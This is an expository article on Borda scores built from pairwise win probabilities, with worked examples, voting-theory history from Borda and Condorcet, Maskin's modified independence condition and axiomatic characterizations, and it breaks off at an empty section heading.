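# Borda scores from pairwise win probabilities, and the axioms that justify using them as value estimates

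## What the Borda score is and how it is computed

The Borda score of an alternative is its average chance of beating another alternative from the same list. The alternatives can be candidates in an election, moves in a game, medical treatments or replies from a chatbot. The score is a number between 0 and 1, and computing it requires only the probability, for each pair, that one alternative beats the other. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and naval engineer whose points system for elections ranks candidates in the same order.

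Several fields use the same average. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, use it for learning problems in which a program tries out options and sees only which of them won. AI leaderboards report a similar score, the mean win rate, which treats test datasets as voters and models as candidates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the Borda score to a language model's choices between pairs of items, averaging the share of comparisons that item i won against each other item j. In medicine, *Ranking of treatments in network meta-analysis* describes the P-score, which averages over the other treatments in the same way. However, each entry in that average measures how confident the analyst can be that one treatment has a larger average effect than another, not the chance that one patient does better than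 another.

### From outcomes to win probabilities

Suppose that every action leads to one of several outcomes, and that these outcomes have an order from worst to best but no meaningful distances between them. Statisticians call such outcomes ordinal. Write P(o|a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a paper on game-playing programs, compute the win probability of a over b as

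P(a≻b) = Σ P(o|a) · [ P(outcome below o | b) + ½ P(o|b) ],

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. For each outcome that a might reach, the bracket holds the chance that b does worse, plus half the chance that b lands on the same outcome. The formula treats the two outcomes as independent draws.

Counting a tie as half a win ensures that P(a≻b) + P(b≻a) = 1 for every pair, because the chances that a does better, that b does better, and that they tie add up to 1. Medical statisticians call this quantity the "probabilistic index", and *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* explains the half as a coin toss that settles each tie. The paper also notes that an index of one half does not mean the two distributions are equal. For example, an action that always reaches level 3 has a win probability of one half against an action that reaches level 5 or level 1 with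 equal chances.

The win probabilities for all pairs form the pairwise matrix. With K actions on the list, the Borda score of a is the average of its row:

B(a) = [1/(K−1)] · Σ P(a≻b), summed over all b other than a.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three actions and five outcome levels, with 5 the best. Action a reaches level 5 with probability 0.6 and level 2 with probability 0.4. Action b reaches level 4 with probability 0.9 and level 1 with probability 0.1. Action c always reaches level 3.

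Action a always beats b when it reaches level 5, which contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. When a reaches level 2, it wins only if b falls to level 1, which contributes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Adding these gives P(a≻b) = 0.64. Action a beats c exactly when it reaches level 5, so P(a≻c) = 0.60, and b beats c exactly when it reaches level 4, so P(b≻c) = 0.90. No two actions ever tie, so subtracting these probabilities from 1 gives the remaining entries.

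| | against a | against b | against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| b | 0.36 | – | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | 0.25 |

Action b has the highest Borda score by a small margin. The calculation used only the order of the level numbers. Averaging those numbers as if they were rewards would give 3.8 for a, 3.7 for b and 3.0 for c, which puts a first. Changing the top level from 5 to 4.5 would preserve the order of the levels and leave every entry in the matrix the same, but it would lower the average for a to 3.5, behind b.

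The three scores add up to 1.50, as they would for any three actions. The sum of all K scores is the sum of the matrix's off-diagonal entries divided by K−1. Those entries form K(K−1)/2 pairs that each sum to 1, so the scores total K/2 and average one half. One action's score can therefore rise only if the other scores on the list fall by the same total amount.

### Equivalent forms

Authors often report the score in another form. The simplest is the sum of wins, W(a), which leaves out the division by K−1. Another is wins minus losses, D(a), which sums P(a≻b) − P(b≻a) over all rivals b. Since P(b≻a) = 1 − P(a≻b), each term equals 2P(a≻b) − 1, so D(a) = 2W(a) − (K−1). A third form averages over all K alternatives, including a itself, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) does with its "average win rate". In the table, that self-comparison has the value one half.

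| Form | In terms of B(a) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | B(a) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Sum of wins | (K−1)·B(a) | 1.24 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| Wins minus losses | (K−1)·(2B(a) − 1) | 0.48 | 0.52 | −1.00 |
| Average including itself | [(K−1)·B(a) + ½]/K | 0.580 | 0.587 | 0.333 |

Every conversion between the four forms multiplies by a positive constant and adds another constant, so all four give the same ranking on a fixed list. Wins minus losses has its midpoint at zero, which makes it convenient for proofs.

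B(a) is also the probability that a beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the other K−1 alternatives. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson et al., 2015) uses this fact to estimate the score without first filling in the whole matrix. Each contest between a and a random opponent is recorded as 1 if a wins and 0 if it loses, and the expected value of that result is B(a).

These equivalences depend on the rule that the two entries for a pair sum to 1, and some ways of counting ties break that rule. Suppose x beats z, and y ties with both. If a tie counts as half a win, the sums are 1.5 for x, 1 for y and 0.5 for z. If a tie counts as nothing, the sums are 1, 0 and 0, so y no longer ranks above z. If a tie counts as a full win for both sides, the sums are 2, 2 and 1, so x no longer ranks above y. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses this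 last convention in its win-rate formula, so it claims only that, without ties, mean win rate and Borda's points rank models identically.

### Why ballot points give the same number

In voting theory, a profile is the collection of all voters' rankings. Chebotarev and Shamis (2006), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, define a profile more broadly, with each person contributing a matrix of pairwise judgements between 0 and 1, where one half means indifference. A positional rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot and ranks the alternatives by total points. Plurality voting, for example, gives one point for first place and none for the others. With K alternatives, the modern form of Borda's rule gives K−1 points for first place, K−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

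Under Borda's rule, the points that a voter gives to a equal the number of alternatives below a on that ballot. Summed over n voters, the points count every case in which some voter puts a above some rival. The same cases can be counted rival by rival. If P(a≻b) is the share of voters who rank a above b, then n·P(a≻b) voters do so, and

points(a) = Σ n·P(a≻b) = n(K−1)·B(a).

Dividing a candidate's ballot points by n(K−1), the maximum possible, gives its average win probability. The argument requires complete rankings, because a blank on a ballot leaves some pairs uncompared.

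The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. The largest possible total is 21 × 3 = 63.

| Candidate | Votes in the three pairwise contests | Ballot points | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 3×8 = 24 | 0.38 |
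| B | 13 + 10 + 21 = 44 | 3×7 + 2×9 + 1×5 = 44 | 0.70 |
| C | 13 + 11 + 14 = 38 | 3×6 + 2×5 + 1×10 = 38 | 0.60 |
| D | 13 + 0 + 7 = 20 | 2×7 + 1×6 = 20 | 0.32 |

Borda knew of the equivalence and proved it for three candidates. His own scale gave one point even for last place, which adds one point per voter to every total. In *The French Connection*, Barnett (2020) translates an example from Borda's memoir in which three candidates receive 16, 21 and 26 pairwise votes from 21 voters, and so have totals of 37, 42 and 47 points. In *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, Goto and Nakada (2026) convert ballot points on the modern scale to wins minus losses, counted in votes, by doubling them and subtracting n(K−1). For the four candidates above, this gives −15, 25, 13 and −23, which sum to zero as they should.

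Borda's rule is the only positional rule whose results depend on the pairwise votes alone, according to *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022). Two elections show that plurality results can differ even when the pairwise votes are the same. In the first, one voter ranks x, y, z and the other z, y, x. In the second, the ballots are y, x, z and z, x, y. Every pair is tied in both elections, and Borda's rule gives each candidate two points both times. Plurality gives y no votes in the first election and one in the second. Borda's rule depends only on the pairwise votes because moving a candidate up one place on a ballot reverses exactly one pairwise judgement and is always worth one point.

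A ballot shows how a single voter places both candidates, whereas the outcome formula assumes independent draws. All 21 voters put B above D, so B's share against D is 1. If we kept only the number of times each candidate took each place and put those frequencies into the formula, B's win probability over D would fall to 0.82, and its win probability over C would rise from 0.48 to 0.60, turning a narrow defeat into a victory. B's average would stay at 44/63, because each place on a ballot holds exactly one candidate, so a candidate's average result against the whole field depends only on the places it took. Losing the record of who stood above whom on each ballot therefore leaves the Borda score unchanged, but may change individual pairwise results.

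### The highest score and the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other with probability above one half. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, and people have disagreed since their time about whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner should win an election. In the three-action example, a is the Condorcet winner, with 0.64 against b and 0.60 against c, but b has the highest Borda score. Action b loses to a but beats c far more reliably than a does, which raises its average above a's. In the 21-voter example, C is the Condorcet winner, with one of its wins by 11 votes to 10, but B has the most points.

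The gap can be much wider. Jamieson and colleagues imagine one option that beats every other with probability 0.51, and a second that beats the first with probability 0.49 and all the rest with certainty. With ten options, the first is the Condorcet winner but has a Borda score of only 0.51, while the second scores 0.94.

Akash and colleagues prove that under strong stochastic transitivity, the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. This condition means that if i beats j and j beats k, each with probability at least 0.5, then i beats k with probability at least as high as the larger of the two. A Condorcet winner then does at least as well as any given rival against every third alternative, so its average win probability is at least as high as the rival's. The three actions violate the condition because a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.90, but a beats c with probability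 only 0.60. A Condorcet winner also may not exist, since pairwise victories can form a cycle, but at least one alternative always has the highest Borda score.

### The score as a value estimate

A value estimate is a number that a decision procedure gives each action in order to choose among them. This number is usually the average reward. Joppen and Fürnkranz use the Borda score instead, citing its behaviour at the extremes, its equal treatment of actions with equal outcomes and its fixed range. The choice of estimate can change the decision. In their example, one action earned 0.1, 1 and 0.1 in three trials and another earned 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but the second wins two thirds of the comparisons between their trials. A Borda score measures how an action compares with the others in a list, not how much reward it will bring, so Joppen and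 Fürnkranz warn against comparing scores from different positions in a game. Even within one position, the score depends on which actions are in the list. Removing c from the three-action example reverses the order of a and b, which then score 0.64 and 0.36. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM Capabilities, a suite of tests for language models, used mean scores instead of mean win rates in 2025, partly because a model's win rate likewise depends on which other models are in the comparison.

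## 1770 to 1951: Borda's points, Condorcet's objection and Arrow's independence condition

Borda presented his voting rule to the French Academy of Sciences on 16 June 1770, and the Academy printed it in 1784. Borda's *On elections by ballot* starts from a fault in plurality voting, which can elect a candidate whom most electors rank last when three or more candidates stand.

His example is the three-candidate election with 21 voters mentioned earlier. Eight vote for A, seven for B and six for C, so A wins. But the thirteen who voted for B or C all put A last, so A would lose head-to-head to either rival by 13 to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than both. He proposed counting the lower places too. Seven of A's eight supporters put C second, and the Borda scores are 0.38 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.62 for C, the reverse of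 the plurality order. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) retells the example with all eight of A's supporters placing B second. The plurality count stays the same, but B now has the highest Borda score, 0.67.

The churchman Nicholas of Cusa had proposed much the same system more than three centuries earlier, in his *Catholic Concordance* of 1433–34. Hägele and Pukelsheim describe it in a chapter of *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008). Cusa wanted to end the intrigue around the election of the king of the Romans, the future Holy Roman Emperor, by seven princes. If there were ten candidates, each elector would receive ten ballots, identical except for the candidate's name, and mark them with points from 1 for the worst candidate to 10 for the best. In 1451 Cusa promoted a slightly amended version for church offices,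 but apparently nobody adopted either version.

### Borda's case for equal steps

Borda justified equally spaced points by considering an elector who ranks A first, B second and C third. B's merit could lie anywhere between A's and C's, and Borda wrote that "one has no reason to say" that the elector placed it nearer to one than to the other. He concluded that the step from third place to second should count the same as the step from second to first, and he extended the reasoning to longer lists. He also regarded all electors as equals, so a given place had to be worth the same on every ballot.

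This argument from ignorance may justify equal steps as a guess about an unknown elector, but it does not show that any real elector's steps are equal. Borda's proof that a candidate's points equal their total votes across all pairwise contests gives firmer support, because that total counts each pairwise judgement once and requires no assumption about distances in merit. Barnett suggests that Borda may have included the proof to win over doubters, since nobody disputed how to decide an election between two candidates.

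Borda also worked out when a plurality winner is certain to have the highest Borda score. In the worst case for A, every elector who does not vote for A ranks A last and votes for the same rival B, while all of A's supporters put B second. If A has a share q of the first places, A's Borda score is q. With K candidates, B scores 1 on the other ballots and (K−2)/(K−1) on A's, which averages to 1 − q/(K−1). A therefore finishes ahead only if q exceeds (K−1)/K, which is two thirds of the votes with three candidates and three quarters with four. If there are at least as many candidates as electors, A needs every vote. Borda remarked that a northern nation required unanimity to elect its king. A commentary printed with the memoir, probably by Condorcet according to the Mathematical Association of America, identifies the nation as Poland and calls Borda's observations "very important and absolutely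 new".

A candidate with an absolute majority of first places can lose under Borda's rule. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A is the first choice of three of the five voters but scores 0.6, while B scores 0.7.

### Condorcet's objection

Condorcet's 1785 book on voting was less favorable than the commentary. In the passage Barnett translates, Condorcet granted that the method of an unnamed "celebrated Geometer" was very simple, but objected, with an example of 81 voters, that it could give a result contrary to what the majority wanted.

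| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins under Borda's rule, with a score of 0.67 against 0.62 for A and 0.20 for C. B has 39 first places and 31 second places, A has 31 first places and 39 second places, and each has 11 last places, so B's lead over A is eight times the difference between the points for first and second place. Condorcet's objection therefore applies to every positional rule that gives more points for first place than for second, because all of them elect B.

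B leads A by eight points because B gets 69 votes against C, nine more than A does, and loses to A by only one vote. Borda's supporters take the nine extra votes as evidence in B's favour, but Condorcet thought they were irrelevant to the choice between A and B.

Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, show why Borda's rule and majority vote can order two alternatives differently. For any two alternatives x and y, they count the voters who rank x above y, then add one for each alternative that those voters place between the two. Borda's rule puts x ahead if this total exceeds the same total for y, while a majority vote compares only the numbers of voters. In Condorcet's example, 41 voters prefer A to B and one of them places C in between, for a total of 42. The other 40 prefer B to A and ten of them place C in between, for a total of 50, so Borda's rule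 puts B ahead of A despite the majority for A. If no voter placed anything between A and B, the two methods would always agree on their order.

The economist Duncan Black proposed a compromise in 1958: elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score. In 1978 Young and Levenglick dismissed this rule as "somewhat ad hoc", because Black had joined the two methods without first asking which properties an election should have. Barberà and Bossert derive the rule from axioms, and believe they are the first to do so.

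### What survives of the Condorcet principle

Borda's rule can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but it cannot rank one last. The scores on any list average one half. If a is a Condorcet winner, every entry in its row of the pairwise matrix is above one half, so B(a), the average of that row, is too. The lowest score cannot exceed the average score, so a does not have the lowest score.

The same reasoning in reverse shows that a Condorcet loser never comes first or ties for first. Every entry in its row is below one half, so its Borda score is too, but the highest score must be at least one half. Both arguments hold for any pairwise matrix in which the two entries for a pair sum to 1, whether or not the entries come from ballots, and even if there are cycles among the other alternatives.

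The protection for Condorcet winners is weak, however. Suppose one of ten options beats each of the others with probability 0.51. Eight of the others are evenly matched among themselves, and all eight always beat the tenth. The Condorcet winner scores 0.51 and ranks ninth, below the eight options that each score about 0.55 and above only the tenth, which scores about 0.05.

According to Doi and Nakamura, Smith (1973) stated that Borda's rule is the only positional rule that never ranks a Condorcet winner last, and Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) stated that it is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser.

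In their own paper, dated April 2026, Doi and Nakamura ask whether some of the remaining rules are better than others in this respect. With three candidates, a positional rule that gives 1 point for first place and 0 for last is fully described by s, the points for second place. Borda's rule has s = 0.5 and plurality has s = 0. They cite earlier calculations, for 101 voters, of the probability that each rule elects a Condorcet loser when there is one. It is 4.7% for plurality, 1.3% at s = 0.2, 0.1% at s = 0.4 and zero at s = 0.5, then rises to 4.5% at s = 1. These figures suggest that moving closer to Borda's rule might remove some failures without adding new ones.

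Doi and Nakamura say that one voting rule dominates another if the profiles at which it elects a Condorcet loser are a proper subset of those at which the other does. Borda's rule never elects a Condorcet loser, so it dominates every other positional rule. They prove that none of the other positional rules dominates another, however close its points are to Borda's.

For example, ten voters rank y, x, z, ten rank z, x, y, and one ranks y, z, x. Then x loses to both y and z by 11 votes to 10. With s = 0.6, x gets 12 points, y gets 11 and z gets 10.6, so this rule elects the Condorcet loser even though it is close to Borda's. Plurality gives x no votes and elects y. Doi and Nakamura construct a profile of this kind for every pairing of a non-Borda rule with another rule, starting with three alternatives and then adding more. One such profile is enough to rule out dominance, so their theorem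 is compatible with the probabilities above. A rule with s = 0.4 still elects Condorcet losers much less often than plurality, but it elects them at some profiles where plurality does not.

### Arrow's independence condition

In 1950 and 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow formalized the idea of an irrelevant comparison. He studied social welfare functions, which turn each profile of individual rankings into one social ranking. His condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that if each voter orders alternatives x and y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x and y is also the same in both. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies IIA together with three milder conditions: it produces a ranking for every possible profile, it puts x above y whenever all voters do, and it has no dictator, a voter whose every strict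 preference it follows.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies IIA, since its result for x and y depends only on how voters rank those two. But the majorities can form a cycle, and then they do not give a ranking. Suppose a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x and a third rank z, x, y. Then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

Borda scores always give a ranking, but they violate Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, shows this with two groups of voters. At first, 45% rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. Then the 45% switch to x, y, z and the others keep their ballots. The Borda winner changes from x to y, even though no voter has changed their ranking of x relative to y.

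| Ballots of the 45% | P(x≻y) | P(x≻z) | P(y≻z) | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| x, y, z | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.775 | 0 |

Nobody changed their order of x and y, but x leads in the first case and y in the second. Only the entry P(y≻z) changed, and it counts toward y's average but not x's.

In this example the ballots change and the list stays fixed, whereas earlier, removing an action reversed the order of the two that remained. Maskin connects the two cases by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last.

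### Maskin's modified condition

The usual argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich. If the 25% moved Rubio from first to last, Kasich would win with 60%. Those voters would still rank Kasich above Trump, so IIA forbids the change of result.

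Maskin accepts this aim but argues that IIA goes further than it needs to. In its place he proposes a modified condition, MIIA. Two profiles must agree on the social ranking of x and y if every voter

- orders x and y the same way in both, and
- places the same number of other alternatives between x and y in both.

MIIA still rules out plurality in the primary example, because the 25% put nobody between Kasich and Trump on either ballot. It also rules out runoff voting. If the groups of 25% and 35% swap sizes, Kasich has the fewest first places on the original ballots and is eliminated, and Trump beats Rubio in the runoff. When Rubio's supporters move him to the bottom, Kasich wins outright.

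Borda's rule satisfies MIIA. The number of points by which a ballot favours x over y is one more than the number of alternatives between them. The total difference is therefore the same in any two profiles where each voter ranks x and y in the same order with the same number of alternatives between them. Maskin's example with 45% and 55% does not count against the rule under MIIA, because z stood between x and y on the first set of ballots and below both on the second.

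He lets that difference matter because it carries information about how strongly voters feel. Suppose that an observer knows nothing about x, y and z in advance, so a voter's three levels of utility are equally likely to belong to them in any order, an assumption called exchangeability. If z lies between x and y in the voter's ranking, x and y have the highest and lowest levels, so the gap between them is the whole range. If z lies above or below both, the gap is only part of the range. Exchangeability makes any given set of three levels as likely in one case as in the other, so the expected gap between x and y is larger when z lies between them.

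If a voter's levels are 10, 7 and 0, for example, the gap between x and y is 10 when z lies between them, 3 when z lies below both and 7 when z lies above both. For a voter with levels of 10, 3 and 0, the last two gaps are swapped. The observer therefore cannot tell whether z above both or z below both indicates the stronger preference between x and y, so Maskin's condition treats the two positions alike. Maskin shows that, without knowing more about the distribution, the observer can infer only that the preference is stronger when z lies between x and y than when it does not.

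This improves on Borda's argument from ignorance because it states what the observer does not know and derives a conclusion from that. The conclusion is weaker than Borda's, since it implies that a preference across two places is stronger on average than a preference across one, but not that it is twice as strong.

Exchangeability is most plausible when a society adopts a rule before it knows what the choices will be, and Maskin defends it on that basis. It is less plausible when the choices are already known. If z is a near copy of x, an observer who finds z between x and y learns little about the distance from x to y. Near copies also cause problems for Borda scores in reward models.

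Maskin rejects asking voters for their utilities instead of inferring them, because nobody can check the answers. An observer can verify that someone prefers x to y by offering the choice, but no similar experiment reveals how strong the preference is. Choices between lotteries measure attitudes to risk, not strength of preference. Voters would also have reason to exaggerate, even with only two alternatives. Some people hold that strength of preference has no place in political elections. Maskin replies that it remains central to welfare economics, where the alternatives are policies and Arrow's framework also applies.

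Maskin's claim that MIIA prevents spoilers depends on defining a spoiler narrowly, as a candidate who changes the order of two others by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top. A candidate who enters in the middle can still change the winner under Borda's rule. In the example with 45% and 55%, y beats x if z does not run, but x wins if z runs and the 45% place z between x and y. Maskin replies that z takes no first places from y and that z's position shows how much the 45% prefer x.

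### The theorem and its other axioms

Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only social welfare function that satisfies MIIA and six other conditions. He also shows that all seven are necessary by giving, for each condition, a rule that violates it but satisfies the other six. The mathematician Gabriel Gendler provided the rule that violates only ranking consistency.

| Condition | What it requires | Rule that breaks only this condition |
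|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Every possible profile leads to a ranking | Majority rule |
| MIIA | As defined above | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Exchanging ballots between voters changes nothing | Borda's rule with unequal weights for voters |
| Neutrality | Relabelling the alternatives relabels the result and changes nothing else | Borda's rule with a points scale that favours one alternative |
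| Positive responsiveness | Raising x against y on some ballots never hurts x against y, and breaks a tie in favour of x | A permanent tie among all alternatives |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top alternative also comes first in the combined group | Gendler's rule |
| Continuity | If x ranks at least level with y at every profile in a sequence, it does so at the profile they approach | Borda's rule, altered at one tied profile and its relabellings |

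Maskin omits Arrow's conditions about unanimity and dictators because they follow from the others. Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness extend the conditions that Kenneth May used in 1952 to single out majority rule for two alternatives. Ranking consistency is related to, but much weaker than, reinforcement, the central axiom in H. Peyton Young's earlier characterization of Borda's rule. According to Maskin, every voting method in practical use satisfies ranking consistency. Nearly all the standard methods also satisfy the other conditions apart from MIIA, so he regards MIIA as the one that separates Borda's rule from its competitors.

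The core of the proof shows why the steps are equal. It uses the cycle again, with a third of the voters holding each of the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If the function put x above y, neutrality and anonymity would require it to put y above z as well, because relabelling x as y, y as z and z as x gives the same three ballots in the same shares. A second relabelling would put z above x, which is impossible in a ranking. The same contradiction arises if y is above x, so x and y must tie.

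Two thirds of these voters put x exactly one place above y, and one third put y two places above x. The tie therefore shows that two voters who put x one place above y offset one voter who puts y two places above x. This ratio follows from symmetry and is not a separate assumption. If the voters may use only these three ballots, MIIA implies that the social ranking of x and y depends only on the share of voters who put x above y. Positive responsiveness then implies that x leads exactly when that share exceeds two thirds, which is also the threshold under Borda's rule.

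For three alternatives, Maskin starts with four profiles in which symmetry forces x and y to tie. One is the cycle and another is its mirror image. In the third, half the voters rank x two places above y and half rank y two places above x. The fourth is the same except that x and y are one place apart. Every profile that gives x and y equal Borda scores is a mixture of these four, apart from shifts of z that, under MIIA, don't affect how x and y are ranked. Ranking consistency applies only to rankings without ties, so Maskin changes each profile slightly in favour of x and combines the results, then does the same in favour of y. As these changes shrink to zero, continuity forces a tie. The function therefore ties x and y wherever Borda's rule does, and positive responsiveness makes it agree with Borda's rule in every other case. Induction extends the result to more than three alternatives.

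The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, each with a strict ranking. Maskin leaves open how far it holds for a finite electorate. He expects it to extend to voters who are indifferent between some alternatives, with tied alternatives sharing the points for their places. He reports that Kim (2023) has confirmed this for three alternatives.

### Gendler's counterexamples

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that without ranking consistency, a rule can meet all of Maskin's other conditions and still disagree with Borda's. Gendler's construction, for three alternatives, sorts the six possible ballots into two families. One contains xyz and its rotations, yzx and zxy, and the other contains xzy and its rotations. The rule counts Borda points separately in each family, multiplies them by the sum of 2 and that family's share of the electorate, and adds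 the results. Points from the family with more voters therefore count for more.

In Gendler's case of 31 voters, 19 put x one place above y, 4 put y one place above x, and 8 put y two places above x. Borda's rule puts y ahead by one point, since 19 − 4 − 16 = −1. The 19 and the 8 form one family, in which x leads by three points, and the other four voters form a second, in which y leads by four. When each family's lead is weighted by 2 plus its share of the voters, x finishes ahead by (2 + 27/31) × 3 − (2 + 4/31) × 4 = 3/31.

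The rule satisfies MIIA because the order of x and y on a ballot and the number of places between them determine which family the ballot belongs to. Gendler proves that the rule also treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally, respects unanimous preferences and responds positively to improvements. It works for a continuum of voters and for any sufficiently large finite electorate.

The flaw appears when two groups are combined. Suppose that of the 31 voters, 19 rank x, y, z; 8 rank y, z, x; and 4 rank y, x, z. In a second group of 17 voters, 6 rank x, z, y; 9 rank y, x, z; and 2 rank y, z, x. Gendler's rule gives the social ranking x, y, z in each group. In the combined electorate of 48, y leads x by one point in both families, so y comes first even though x won in each group. Borda's rule puts y first in both groups and in the combined electorate.

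Gendler calls this way of combining the families "pathological", and few people would want to use it. But it shows that MIIA, equal treatment and positive responsiveness are not enough to single out Borda's rule. This does not contradict Maskin's theorem, which also requires ranking consistency.

When voters may use only the three ballots of one cycle and the electorate is finite, Gendler proves that MIIA, anonymity and neutrality leave just three possibilities: Borda's rule, its exact reverse and a permanent tie. Requiring the function to respect unanimity removes the last two. For an infinite electorate, Gendler uses the axiom of choice to construct further exceptions. Requiring either positive responsiveness or measurability rules these out, where measurability means that the function does not depend on sets of voters too irregular to have a size.

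### Why a bare matrix is not enough

Applying MIIA requires knowing how many alternatives each voter places between a given pair, which a pairwise matrix does not record. The two elections described earlier have the same matrix because every pair is tied. Both voters place y between x and z in the election with ballots (x, y, z) and (z, y, x), but neither places anything between x and z in the election with ballots (y, x, z) and (z, x, y).

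The matrix does determine the total number of alternatives ranked between x and z on ballots that favour x, minus the total on ballots that favour z. By the identity that Barberà and Bossert use, this net figure equals x's Borda points minus z's, less the majority margin of x over z. It is zero in both elections. However, MIIA compares profiles voter by voter, so the net figure cannot show whether its conditions hold.

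Maskin's theorem therefore applies where each voter, or each test that stands in for a voter, ranks the whole list, so it does not directly cover a table of win probabilities collected from people who each compared only two chatbot replies. Borda scores can still be calculated from such a table, but justifying them requires axioms that refer only to the pairwise entries.

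## 1973 to 1981: the axioms that single out Borda among positional voting rules

The cancellation axiom, which refers only to pairwise entries, requires a rule to rank all alternatives equal whenever every pair of them is tied. In 1974 H. Peyton Young combined it with three other axioms and proved that only Borda's rule satisfies all four.

Condorcet had used an example to test a rule that Borda had already proposed, whereas Young started from axioms and derived the rule. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, traces this approach to Arrow, whose impossibility theorem derives dictatorship as the only social welfare function that satisfies IIA and respects unanimous preferences.

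In 1952, May derived a rule that people do use, majority voting between two alternatives. If x and y have equal support, swapping their names on every ballot gives the same profile with the voters in a different order. A rule that treats all voters and both alternatives alike must therefore declare a tie. May's third condition, positive responsiveness, then implies that the alternative with more support wins in every other case.

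Young wrote in 1975 that Arrow's work "leaves open the problem of defining what can be done". Arrow and May had both kept the set of voters fixed. The 1970s results for three or more alternatives came from comparing electorates of different sizes.

### Reinforcement and points

The reinforcement axiom relates a rule's results for two separate groups of voters to its result for the combined group. If the rule produces rankings and a ranks at least as high as b in both groups, then a must rank at least as high as b in the combined group, and strictly higher if it ranked strictly higher in at least one of the two. If the rule only chooses winners and the two groups share any winners, the combined group must elect exactly those shared winners.

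Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, motivates reinforcement with two districts that merge: an alternative that wins in both should win in the union. Myerson also connects the axiom to how voters plan. Suppose a change to a bloc's ballots would help j against i, given how everyone else votes. If the same change could help i against j when the others vote differently, the bloc would need to predict their votes before deciding whether to make the change. Myerson proves that reinforcement rules out such reversals, and that the converse holds if all alternatives tie when nobody votes.

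In 1973 Smith proved that neutrality and reinforcement lead to points systems. Young proved the result for rankings in 1974 and for choices of winners in 1975. As Merlin states it, a rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement must give fixed points for each place on a ballot. It may also use a second set of points to break ties, a third to break any that remain, and so on.

The proof considers two alternatives, a and b, and counts how often each takes each place. If a and b take every place equally often, symmetry forces them to tie. With three alternatives, four small groups of ballots account for all such ties:

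- abc, bca and cab
- acb, bac and cba
- cab and cba
- acb and bca

In each group, some relabelling moves a to b's position and leaves the group as a whole unchanged. Maskin's later proof starts from essentially these four tied profiles. By reinforcement, adding a tied group never changes the order of a and b, so that order can depend only on the differences between their place counts.

Reinforcement also implies that if two sets of differences put a ahead, so does any weighted average of them. The differences that favour a therefore form a convex region, and so do those that favour b. A flat boundary separates the two regions, and its slope gives the points for each place. Showing that higher places earn more points takes a further axiom, such as monotonicity.

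One more axiom is needed to rule out the extra sets of points. Smith and Young call it an Archimedean or continuity condition, and Myerson calls it overwhelming majority. It requires that if one group of voters is copied often enough, adding a single copy of another group may break a tie among the first group's winners but must not overturn its decision. Suppose a rule counts first places and uses second places to break ties. With one ballot abc and one ballot bca, a and b have one first place each, and b wins on second places. If this pair is copied a million times and one more ballot abc is added, a has one more first place than b and wins. The added ballot changes the winner however many times the pair is copied, which cannot happen under a rule with just one set of points.

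Smith and Young assumed that every ballot is a ranking. Myerson showed that a rule satisfying neutrality, reinforcement and overwhelming majority must add up points even if voters choose from any finite set of ballots. His result therefore also covers approval voting, in which voters mark as many alternatives as they like, and ballots that list pairwise judgements, even if those judgements contain a cycle.

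### What cancellation adds

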